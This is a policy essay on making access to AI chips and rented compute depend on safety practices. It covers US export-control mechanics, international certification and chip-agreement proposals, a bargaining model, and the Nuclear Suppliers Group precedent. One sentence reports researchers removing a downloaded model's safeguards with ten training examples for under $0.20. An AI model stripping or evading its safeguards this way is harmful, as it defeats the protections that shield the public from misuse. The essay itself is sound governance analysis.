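# Making access to allied AI chips and cloud computing depend on safety practices

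## How access to AI chips is controlled, and what a condition can ask for

Export controls on AI chips are government rules on who abroad may buy the specialised processors that train and run AI models. The United States has had strict controls since October 2022, when it barred the sale of high-end AI chips to China, and it and a few partners hold most of the world's supply. The processing power these chips provide is called compute, whether a customer buys the chips or rents access through a cloud provider. Governments already attach conditions to compute, most of which concern the buyer's nationality, its alliances or its dealings with China. In principle, governments could also make access depend on whether the recipient tests its models, reports accidents and secures its buildings.

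### A short supply chain

Governments can control compute mostly because it is physical, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, stresses that chips come from a narrow supply chain. Only a few firms work at each stage.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia designs the chips that supply over 60 percent of the world's AI compute. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) gave about three-fifths in November. The consultancy Futurum credits Nvidia with 95 percent of the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres and its rival AMD with about 4.5 percent, according to the Chinese business reporter 郑 (2026), in *没有黄仁勋的英伟达，还能守住芯片霸主地位吗？*. These figures can both be right, because Google and Amazon design AI chips that are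 not GPUs. Google holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and about three-quarters of that runs on its own designs, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*. Buyers who dislike Nvidia's terms can therefore go to another supplier, but they mostly cannot avoid Washington's terms, since all four companies are American. China's Huawei is the main exception.

Fabrication is even more concentrated. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) had a record 72.5 percent of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Those shares cover chips of every grade. Egan put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about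 90 percent in mid-2025. TSMC relies on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that cutting-edge chips require. Capacity is also short, so a supplier that turns one buyer away can sell to another. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) attributed the quarter's growth partly to continued supply constraints in advanced processes.

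AI chips are designed in the United States, but they are made in Taiwan, and the key machines come from the Netherlands. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), concluded that the United States does not control all the chokepoints and that its strategy depends on its allies. Egan was more optimistic, saying the United States has "control or leverage" over every critical part, though that claim depends heavily on what counts as leverage. CSIS found that most allies can add chips to a control list on their own authority, but that, with the possible exception of the European Union, they have little power to restrict particular uses of a product beyond weapons of mass destruction and military applications. An ally that wanted to license chips according to how carefully the buyer tests its models would probably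 need new law.

Control over chips also becomes less effective over time. Egan cites research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves about every eight months. After four years, or six halvings, a model that once took 64,000 chips would take 1,000. A condition attached to very large purchases can therefore cover developers at the frontier but miss those who later match the same capability with far fewer chips.

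### How an export licence works

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan wants to sell a rack of Nvidia chips to a Malaysian data-centre company. The sale needs an American licence even though neither party is American. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses such exports, arrives at this requirement in several steps.

Control of access to AI chips starts from the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of sensitive products that gives each entry a code and a technical description. For AI chips, the description is based on total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 16,000, and it gets the same score if it performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Real chips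 usually follow roughly this pattern, with peak speed tending to rise as bit length falls, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments. Multiplying by bit length keeps a seller from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed in another number format.

The rules also depend on a chip's destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and group D:5 holds those under an American arms embargo, including China. Malaysia is not in D:5, but since 19 November 2026 advanced chips going to Malaysia and four other countries have needed a licence. BIS explained in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it requires the licence because it sees a higher than normal risk that these chips will be diverted.

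Controls can also depend on who the buyer is and what it will do. The Entity List names companies and institutions that may not receive American goods without a licence. An end-use control requires a licence because of what someone will do with an item, whatever the destination. For decades these controls covered weapons of mass destruction. In October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China, which CSIS describes as a major change of policy. If a government can make a licence depend on one civilian use, it can in principle make it depend on another, such as training a large model that nobody has tested.

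The foreign direct product rule brings the Taiwanese seller under American law. A product made abroad falls under US controls if it, or the equipment that made it, is the direct product of American technology or software. CSIS judged that under a December 2024 expansion of the rule, aimed at chipmaking equipment, effectively all chips in the world count as American in origin. No ally has a meaningful equivalent. When BIS rewrote its rules in November 2026, it kept the worldwide scope of the version of the foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

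The obligations continue after delivery. The Malaysian company may need a new licence if it later sells the rack to a firm in Thailand, which is a re-export, or to another firm in Malaysia, which is an in-country transfer.

Officials review licence applications under a stated policy. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each application on its merits. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports of Nvidia's H200 chip and its equivalents to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Officials can also attach conditions to the licences they grant. A buyer that expects many shipments can seek advance approval as a validated end user (VEU), which lets it receive controlled items without a licence for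 each one. Approved data centres must report to BIS twice a year on the eligible items they hold, including the date of each delivery and who received it (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS could use the same channel to require incident reports.

BIS can't easily take back a chip that sits in a foreign building, but it can refuse the next one. That threat is strong because the world's stock of AI compute is growing quickly, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to Epoch AI's estimate. If that continues, a country that holds 5 percent of the total and receives nothing more will hold under half a percent two years later, even if all its chips still work.

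### Renting instead of buying

When a customer rents compute, the chips stay in the provider's data centre, and the customer sends in data and code over a network and gets results back. Rules written for shipments fit this badly, because a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on the same chip in a third country. BIS (2026) said it issued the November 2026 rule to keep remote computing in third countries from circumventing the limits on physical exports.

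Its solution was to keep regulating the hardware. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute to companies headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. If the data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get the licence.

Safety conditions are easier to attach to rented compute than to chips that are sold. A provider can suspend an account quickly, and it has some information about how much compute each customer uses, though not necessarily about what it is used for. There are also few providers. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, although not all of it is for rent. A government could reach customers in most of the world by placing a duty on a handful of domestic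 companies. This usually takes the form of a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which requires a provider to establish who its customers are.

### Loyalty, diversion and safety

A loyalty condition depends on a recipient's allegiance, as judged by its nationality, alliances, suppliers or investments in the supplying country's economy. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates one such condition. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, even if the company operates elsewhere. If two data centres in Norway had the same chips, guards and customers, but one had a Norwegian parent and the other a Chinese parent, exporters would need a licence only for the second. Its managers could not remove that requirement by changing how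 they run the data centre.

The dangers BIS cites to justify such rules overlap with those safety researchers worry about. The November rule mentions more effective weapons of mass destruction and targeted cyber-disruption, and Egan reports expert warnings about biological weapons and autonomous cyberattacks. But a test based on where a company is headquartered does not address a company from a friendly country that trains an equally dangerous model.

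A diversion condition aims to stop chips or computing time from reaching a barred party. The January 2026 BIS rule on sales to China contains several. The buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, the applicant must list remote users connected with eight named places, and an independent laboratory must examine every shipment before it leaves the United States. The laboratory confirms that the chips are the ones the exporter described. This is not a safety test, since no one examines the models that will run on the chips.

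A safety condition requires the recipient to evaluate its models, report incidents or meet security standards. An evaluation is a structured test, before or after release, of what a model can do and how it behaves. For example, a licence could require a data centre's owner to admit outside testers before any tenant releases a large model trained there, and to report serious accidents within a few days.

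Security standards are the awkward part of that definition because they can serve two purposes. A data centre might lock its server room, log every visitor and encrypt a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. These measures protect against a careless operator, whose contractor could otherwise walk out with a copy of a dangerous model that then turns up on a public forum. They protect equally well against a rival state's intelligence service. A rule that requires these measures may have either purpose, and its wording need not reveal which. According to a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the AI Diffusion Rule that BIS issued in January 2025 was to give access to those willing to accept "certain safety and security mitigations", a phrase that fits either purpose.

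The provisions around a standard usually help show whether it is meant to improve safety. Safety is at least part of the aim if the standard comes with requirements for what models can do and how they behave. A developer can fully comply with a standard that covers only the custody of chips and weights and still release a model that no one has tested.

### Two questions for any condition

Labels are therefore a poor guide, and it is better to look at who would lose or gain access. If an ally that failed the requirement would lose access and a non-ally that met it would gain access, then access depends on safety practices rather than loyalty.

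Access to chips depends on safety practices only if the supplying country's decision changes with the developer's conduct. Suppose a developer in a country called Tarsia has ordered 100,000 chips, and the supplying country's rules require it to submit its largest models to outside evaluation and report serious incidents. Tarsia is a treaty ally and hosts the supplying country's air bases. If the chips keep arriving after the developer skips the evaluations and conceals an accident, the requirement is optional in practice. Now suppose Tarsia belongs to no alliance and buys its telephone networks from Huawei. If the supplying country refuses to sell even though the developer passes every evaluation and reports every incident, it is basing its decision on Tarsia's foreign ties rather than the developer's safety practices.

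Mixed answers are probably more common. If a negligent ally loses its chips but a careful outsider never gets any, the safety condition applies only to allies, and outsiders have no reason to meet it. If an outsider can earn access while an ally keeps it regardless, the condition applies only to outsiders. The November 2026 rule partly resembles this second case, though it distinguishes between companies. In Malaysia and the other four countries, a buyer with an American parent is exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files reports, while a local competitor has to apply. Cutting off a negligent ally is also harder for a supplier than admitting a careful outsider, because the supplier would have to confront the ally over something the ally considers its own business.

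These questions don't establish whether a requirement has anything to do with safety, which depends on its content. Suppose Tarsia, an ally, resells chips to a barred country, loses access, and regains it after tightening control of its warehouses. The answer to both questions is yes, even though the practice Tarsia had to change was how it guards chips.

Neither question can usually be answered from a rule's text, and many rules are never tested by an ally openly failing to comply, so the evidence has to come from their history: what the supplier demanded and of whom, who checked, what followed a breach, and how politics affected the arrangement. Politics can matter more than the other factors. The AI Diffusion Rule set out licensing tiers for the whole world. Four months after issuing it, amid protests from industry and American partners, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule,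 and in November 2026 it formally rescinded the rule, still unenforced.

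## Proposals to trade compute for safety practices

Since 2023, several researchers have proposed that the countries that control advanced AI chips should sell them only to countries that regulate AI development well. Their proposals are one side of a wider American debate about who should get the chips. Sam Winter-Levy, writing for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (2024), drew on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials to describe three strategies in that debate.

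Supporters of control would keep advanced chips, large data centres and model weights within a small group of close allies. Supporters of diffusion would sell widely and quickly, so that other countries build on American technology before Chinese companies reach those markets. Supporters of leverage would sell country by country, in return for something from each. Control tends to appeal to people who expect dramatic advances within a few years, which would make even a short lead valuable. Many supporters of diffusion expect AI to spread slowly over decades, as electricity did.

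Some supporters of control argue on safety grounds that if three or four countries race to build frontier models, each will have less time for testing than if only two do. That argument counts against selling to a careful outsider as much as to a careless one, so it gives recipients no reason to change their conduct. Only using access as leverage does that, and the change need not concern safety. Winter-Levy describes Lennart Heim, an analyst at RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI as wanting to trade chips for incident reports, protection of model weights and national AI safety institutes. Others would trade them for loyalty, in the form of distance from Huawei, votes at the United Nations or military bases. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) read the AI Diffusion Rule as an attempt to make both kinds of leverage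 official policy.

### Certifying countries

A supplier that wants to reward safe practices has to find out who follows them. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) to certify countries. National regulators would oversee companies, and the IAIO would assess the regulators.

To win a certificate, the imaginary Tarsia would need a law with three kinds of licence. The first would cover any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations. The developer would describe its data, hardware and training plan in advance, and either the developer or an outside party would evaluate the risks. The second would cover the developer, which would have to show that its systems were secure and that it had obeyed the rules in the past. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their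 operators would account for every chip, turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who train frontier models. The IAIO would check that Tarsia had such a law and could enforce it. It would inspect developers only if Tarsia asked, which would limit how many foreigners could learn their secrets.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these refusals a condition of certification. Usually a group of states has to agree to punish a rule-breaker, and each state hopes that another will bear the burden. Here the punishment would happen by default, and a government that spared a rule-breaker would risk its own certificate. The arrangement could still collapse if a few large markets left. There is a working precedent in aviation,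 where the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet international safety standards and can bar the airlines of those that do not.

In a footnote, Trager and colleagues say that a certificate would probably be a "necessary, but not a sufficient" condition for buying chips, because governments already weigh other factors. A country outside the alliance could therefore pass every inspection and still be refused chips, though even an ally would lose access if it were negligent.

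*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its limits on exports to states without international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set safeguards for frontier AI and judge which countries comply. Members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to countries that do not comply, and would reconsider if a country came into compliance. The agreement would not restrict ordinary chips. Belfield estimates that it would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

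Belfield would build up to this in four stages. Suppliers would first give each advanced chip an identity number and report transfers to a registry. Auditors would then trace who holds the chips, and manufacturers would later add features such as location checks. Members would withhold chips from countries without proper safeguards only in the last stage. The earlier stages address only the diversion of chips, so governments could stop partway with a better system for catching smugglers but no safety condition. Belfield also thinks the agency would probably start with American allies and without China, although China could in principle gain access by complying.

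*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) puts more weight on what members would receive. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home and to sharing its benefits, especially with poorer members, which could include subsidised use of models, reserved computing capacity or cash. They would also keep chips, large amounts of cloud compute and dangerous model weights from non-member countries. Inspectors from a central body would check compliance, as would other members and the intelligence services of powerful members. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

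O'Keefe would open membership to most countries that accept the package, so this proposal comes closest to making access depend on safety practices for both allies and other countries. But O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies should be able to join. Rewarding members with chips is also risky, because a country could take the chips and then leave.

All of these schemes depend on governments to police their own developers honestly. O'Keefe concedes that a government may go easy on a national champion, or may build frontier AI itself. Trager and colleagues leave military AI out of their scheme. A certifier would have trouble even telling whether a government has rules for military AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), a survey of AI rules, excludes defence and national security because governments often don't publish those rules,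 so outsiders cannot tell a secret rule from no rule.

### Putting the condition on the chip

Export controls rely on someone being able to check what a buyer does with chips after the sale, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls provide no way to do this. Some researchers would therefore attach the safety condition to the hardware.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) outlines a "safety-conditioned export framework" in which chipmakers gain wider markets by building in tamper-resistant modules. Gomes suggests three starting rules. The hardware would keep a signed record of every large training run, tie the most capable models to registered copies, and check in periodically with an oversight authority. A chip that missed its check-in would lose some of its capability. Regional bodies under organisations such as the African Union or ASEAN would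 verify the results, so that richer countries would not do all the judging. The record would show that a training run took place and how large it was, but not whether anyone tested the resulting model.

Tao Burga, of the Institute for Progress, proposes a narrower scheme in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a company in a middle-tier country could import the equivalent of 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips a year without a licence. Burga would cut that to 200 in less trusted countries and suspected smuggling hotspots, including India, Malaysia and Singapore, but keep the higher limit for chips with a "High Security" certificate from BIS. To earn the certificate, a chipmaker would have to show that it could verify a chip's location from the time the chip takes to answer a signal, or that the chip would slow down sharply if used in a forbidden place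 or for a forbidden purpose. Either feature would also have to resist tampering. The limits Burga wanted to change ended when the rule was rescinded, but BIS could apply the same method to other limits.

This approach is easier to administer than judging a buyer's conduct, because a single approval covers every identical chip. It also has a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted sensitive data from ordinary export rules if companies encrypted it to a set standard. Burga notes that all the major American cloud providers now offer storage that meets the standard. But the approach rewards chipmakers for good engineering, so a careless laboratory in Mumbai could buy 1,700 certified chips a year without any review of how it tests its models. Burga would not extend this approach to China or Russia, since a determined state might defeat the security features.

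### Pausing and pacing

Some proposals restrict compute for safety without offering it as a reward for safe practices. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes creating the ability to stop all training runs above a set amount of compute, using registries, export controls, production quotas and caps built into chips. The same limit would apply to every developer, regardless of its safety record.

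Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that advanced systems may fail in ways that no one can foresee. This challenges any scheme that relies on evaluations, because tests look for dangers that someone has already thought of. They would use tests only to adjust the ceiling as training becomes more efficient. If they are right, a country could meet every condition in good faith and still produce a catastrophic model. A certificate would then be useful mainly for the security and reporting duties that come with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would also put pressure on outsiders by having its parties block, by default, any sale of AI chips to countries that had not joined.

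*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the head of the AI developer Anthropic, calls for slower AI development and proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this last step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

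China would therefore gain no chips by meeting the standards, and none of the three steps makes an ally's access to chips depend on meeting them. In Winter-Levy's terms, Amodei favours control in dealing with China. He relies on law and agreement among democracies, rather than on trade as Trager, Belfield and O'Keefe do.

### How much a supplier can ask for

A simple model shows the limits of any such trade. Let V be the value of access to the recipient, C the total cost of the conditions, and A the value of the recipient's best alternative. The recipient accepts if

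V − C ≥ A

so the conditions can cost at most V − A.

Suppose that, in arbitrary units, access is worth 10 to Tarsia and its best alternative is worth 6. The supplier can then impose conditions that together reduce the value of access by up to 4 before Tarsia is better off with the alternative. If a rival supplier improves and the alternative rises to 9, the conditions can reduce the value of access by only 1. A 50% improvement in the alternative therefore cuts the supplier's bargaining room by 75%.

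Demands for investment, loyalty and safety all reduce the deal's advantage over Tarsia's alternative. Suppose the alternative is still worth 6, and the supplier wants Tarsia to invest in the supplier's economy, which lowers the deal's value to Tarsia by 2, and to remove its Huawei equipment, which lowers it by another 1.5. The deal is then worth only 0.5 more than the alternative. Tarsia would now reject the deal if it also included an evaluation requirement that lowered its value by 1, even though Tarsia would have accepted that requirement on its own. Tarsia cares only about the total, so the supplier chooses which demand to drop. Safety is a likely choice because the supplier can keep most of the gain from an investment but shares the gain from a safer model with the rest of the world.

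Some of the proposals would give countries more reason to accept safety conditions in exchange for access. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing proposal would raise the value of access. Trager and colleagues would lower the cost of complying by having the IAIO monitor companies on behalf of countries that cannot afford a capable regulator. Safety conditions may also be less of a burden than they seem, because Tarsia's government presumably wants to know whether a model built in the country is dangerous.

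Doubts about the supplier have the opposite effect. Suppose Tarsia thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the supplier will cut it off whatever Tarsia does, leaving it with the alternative. Access is then worth 9 on average (three-quarters of 10 plus a quarter of 6), and the room falls from 4 to 3. Buyers have some reason for such doubts. In 2026 the United States began requiring a licence for any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere in the world, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. Allies could not avoid the interruption by having good safety practices.

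Real negotiators have to guess all these values. Winter-Levy warns that American officials will give away a major technology for minor concessions if they underrate their position, and will lose deals and push potential partners towards China if they overrate it. Bargaining also takes time, which lowers the value of what the buyer finally gets.

### What China can offer instead

For many countries the best alternative would come from China, but most of the evidence suggests that China cannot yet replace American chips on a large scale. In late 2024, Winter-Levy reported that Chinese factories had low yields on advanced chips and could not meet demand at home, so China was unlikely to export many. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, written about the January 2025 rule, described Huawei as at least one to two generations behind Nvidia and unable to fill the gap in the short term.

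More recent evidence supports the same conclusion, though less directly. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC's small market share suggests that Chinese manufacturing remains far behind overall, but it is only indirect evidence about AI chips. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, but it has an interest in saying so because it competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for tighter controls on them. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) is better evidence because it criticises the controls but still accepts that they limit Chinese companies' compute.

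The Chinese government could send a few thousand chips to a country it wanted to win over, even while China's own companies were short of them. That many chips would matter a great deal to a small country, but they would not be enough to support a frontier AI developer.

The alternative also depends on what the recipient wants to do. A country that wants to train frontier models needs large numbers of the best chips and has few suppliers to choose from, while one that mainly wants to run models can manage with fewer, older chips. Winter-Levy thought that China might soon compete for this second kind of business by building data centres inside countries that American companies would serve only from abroad. A country that mainly wants to run models may not need Chinese chips either. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a powerful reasoning model whose weights anyone can download,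 and Gomes notes that countries without advanced chips can run smaller open models on conventional servers.

In the model's terms, the alternative may be close to 9 for a country that only wants to use AI and well below 6 for one that wants to build it. This suits safety conditions fairly well, because the certification schemes aim mainly at large training runs. However, conditions on large clusters would not reach someone who removed the safeguards from a downloaded model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

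### Leverage that shrinks with use

Refusing to sell chips to a country gives it a reason to make its own or buy them elsewhere. Critics of export controls cite several examples. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which they say mainly shrank the market for British firms. American controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow. When Saudi Arabia faced limits on buying American chips, it expanded its joint ventures with Chinese companies and invested $400 million in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu. Chatham House similarly says that DeepSeek made better use of memory and synthetic data because it could not rely on the most advanced chips.

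Belfield replies that the existing controls already create these incentives. The chip supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build, and Belfield thought in 2024 that an independent one was years if not decades away. Advanced chips also go out of date quickly, so a country cannot protect itself from a later refusal by stockpiling them.

This reply works only if safety conditions replace existing restrictions. If a supplier adds them on top, they increase the burden on buyers and give them another reason to leave. But a safety condition has the advantage over a loyalty condition that the buyer can do something to meet it. A country that cannot buy chips because it has no regulator can set one up, whereas a company that cannot buy them because of where its parent has its headquarters can only look elsewhere. That advantage disappears if the supplier would refuse the country anyway,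 which is why the caveat in Trager and colleagues' footnote is so damaging.

Suppliers are also tempted to use their leverage quickly because it may shrink. Some supporters of using leverage want to extract concessions before Chinese chip production grows. Setting up a treaty organisation with inspectors takes much longer than making an investment deal, so suppliers in a hurry are more likely to choose the deal.

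### Who sets the standard

Poorer countries have reason to distrust a system in which rich ones decide who is safe enough to buy chips. One industry source told Winter-Levy that country-by-country limits could become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusts each government. CSIS expected even allies such as Poland and the Baltic states to resent their treatment under the January 2025 rule. Belfield acknowledges that the Secure Chips Agreement could draw the same criticism as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only some states to hold nuclear weapons.

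Losing access could be serious for countries with little compute. Gomes cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors used for AI. O'Keefe admits that earlier benefit-sharing programmes, such as those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, disappointed many countries in the Global South, and that China may offer technology with fewer conditions. O'Keefe therefore proposes letting the recipients lead the design of the benefits.

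Generous benefits would not give those countries a say in the standard. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, a response to Amodei, argues that a body wider than any one coalition, working with the United Nations, should have the authority to certify dangerous systems. Trager and colleagues would also give countries without frontier AI seats on the IAIO's board. But they warn that powerful states may refuse to join unless they get extra influence, such as weighted votes or permanent seats. The states with most of the chips need the organisation least, so it would probably have to give them more power than poorer members think fair. Poorer members might still accept this if a certificate reliably brought them chips, but they would have little reason to if suppliers could still turn them down.

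### Rules at home

A supplier country that demands evaluations abroad might not require them of its own developers. Trager and colleagues assume that the leading AI states have begun to regulate at home, and Belfield's proposal starts with domestic regulation. The United States has made little progress on such regulation. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but Amodei was still outlining possible national legislation in November 2026.

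Even an ambitious American framework might require less than it appears to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) commented on a proposal for mandatory pre-release testing of models by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. The institute also doubted that officials could easily define a "critical safety incident". Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials had not settled which incidents it covered. An ally that had to report serious AI incidents in exchange for chips could fairly ask how the US defined them.

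A supplier could correctly reply that a dangerous model is dangerous wherever someone builds it, and that the supplier's own failings do not make foreign evaluations useless. But this does not help much in a negotiation. If Tarsia's developers must wait for test results while their American competitors release models freely, Tarsia loses sales as well as paying for the tests. It would lose less if American developers had to meet the same requirement.

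## The Nuclear Suppliers Group: safeguards as a condition of supply

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement borrows its main idea from nuclear trade, where suppliers have for half a century asked buyers to accept international inspection. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), an informal body of 48 governments, writes the supply conditions its members share. Supplier countries formed it in response to India's explosion of a nuclear device in May 1974, which used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

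The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members never to acquire nuclear weapons. Neither India nor France, a major supplier, had joined it. In 1975 France met in London with Canada, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany, according to the group's own history in the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) document *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Other suppliers joined the talks, and the IAEA, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, published their common guidelines in *Communication Received from Certain Member States* (1978), usually cited as INFCIRC/254.

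### What a supplier must obtain

Suppose Tarsia, an imaginary country without nuclear weapons, wants to buy a reactor from France. French officials first check the trigger list, which covers materials and equipment especially designed or prepared for nuclear use. Selling anything on the list triggers a requirement for IAEA inspection in the buyer's country. Reactors are on the list, so France should obtain several commitments before licensing the sale. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands* (2011) gives these commitments in a revised text.

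Tarsia's government must formally rule out any use that would result in a nuclear explosive. It must agree with France on how to protect the reactor and its fuel from theft. It must have an agreement in force under which the IAEA applies safeguards, which are checks of records and sites to detect whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. Tarsia needs France's consent before passing on the most sensitive items, such as weapons-usable material. Any later recipient of the reactor must give the same assurances as Tarsia.

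If the IAEA can no longer apply safeguards, France and Tarsia should work out another way to verify what happens to the equipment. If Tarsia refuses, it should return the equipment, and anything derived from it, on request. A reactor that has run for 20 years is hard to return, so the right to demand it back may matter less than the supply of fuel. A reactor needs fresh fuel every year or two, which gives suppliers continuing leverage over the buyer, much as chip suppliers have with each new generation of chips.

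The guidelines also apply to members, most of which import nuclear goods and have to give the same assurances as outsiders. The exception is the five recognised nuclear-armed states, because the safeguards condition covers only countries without nuclear weapons. The complaint that suppliers ask of others what they don't do at home therefore arises in nuclear trade too.

The guidelines are not legally binding. Each government applies them through its own export law and decides alone on each licence. The NSG has no formal secretariat or general budget, and it does not vote on individual sales. However, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation explains that under a "no undercut" policy, a member that refuses a sale informs the others so that they can refuse it too.

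### From one reactor to the whole country

The first guidelines required safeguards only on what suppliers sold. A buyer could accept inspections of an imported reactor while running an uninspected one it had built itself. The NSG was inactive from 1978 to 1991, so this gap remained.

A committee at the NPT's 1990 review conference recommended that suppliers close this gap. Soon afterwards it emerged that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme using imported industrial equipment that was not on the trigger list. In Warsaw in 1992, NSG members agreed to the full-scope safeguards rule, under which they would sell listed items to countries without nuclear weapons only if those countries accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material, present and future. The members also wrote a second set of guidelines to cover dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary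 industrial uses.

The 1992 rule made access depend on how a country ran its entire nuclear programme, not just on how it treated a particular import. An equivalent for AI would require a developer that bought American chips to submit all its large models for evaluation, including any it trained on Chinese chips.

The rule had two exceptions. It did not cover agreements made on or before 3 April 1992 or, for countries that joined later, agreements made before they joined. Suppliers could also make transfers that were essential to the safe operation of existing plants. Russia used the first exception to build two reactors at Kudankulam, India, under a 1988 agreement. In 2001 it used the second to ship fuel to India's Tarapur power station, over the objections of most other members.

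### A separate inspector

The NSG's members decide what to require, but they leave inspections to the IAEA, whose staff check whether the buyer is complying and whose Board of Governors considers serious breaches. The suppliers then decide how to respond. In 2005 they adopted a procedure for suspending transfers to countries that violate their safeguards agreements, with each government making its own decision.

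Because the IAEA does the inspecting, a government that wants to sell a reactor doesn't have to judge its own customer, and the buyer doesn't have to open its plants to officials from a commercial rival. Trager and colleagues copied this arrangement for AI, as did Belfield. But suppliers learn from it only what the inspectors are allowed to find out. In Iraq, the IAEA inspected the sites that Iraq declared, while the weapons work went on elsewhere.

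The Additional Protocol, finished in 1997, was the remedy. A country that adopts it gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places that hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops and uranium mines. Inspectors can also take environmental samples and ask to see undeclared sites. A total of 144 states have ratified an Additional Protocol, according to *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026), by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons.

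President George W. Bush proposed in 2004 that suppliers sell civilian nuclear equipment only to countries that had signed the protocol. The NSG never agreed. It decides by consensus, and Argentina and Brazil, both members, had not adopted the protocol. They relied on a joint system in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants.

In 2011 members settled for a narrower rule on enrichment and reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing separates plutonium from used fuel. Either can produce material for a bomb. A supplier should transfer this technology only to an NPT member in full compliance with the treaty. The buyer must have effective export controls, an agreement with the supplier on peaceful use, and no unresolved serious breach before the IAEA's board. It must also meet agreed standards of physical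 protection and commit to the IAEA's safety standards. For an enrichment plant, the supplier should seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 percent, and should deliver the equipment in a form the buyer cannot copy.

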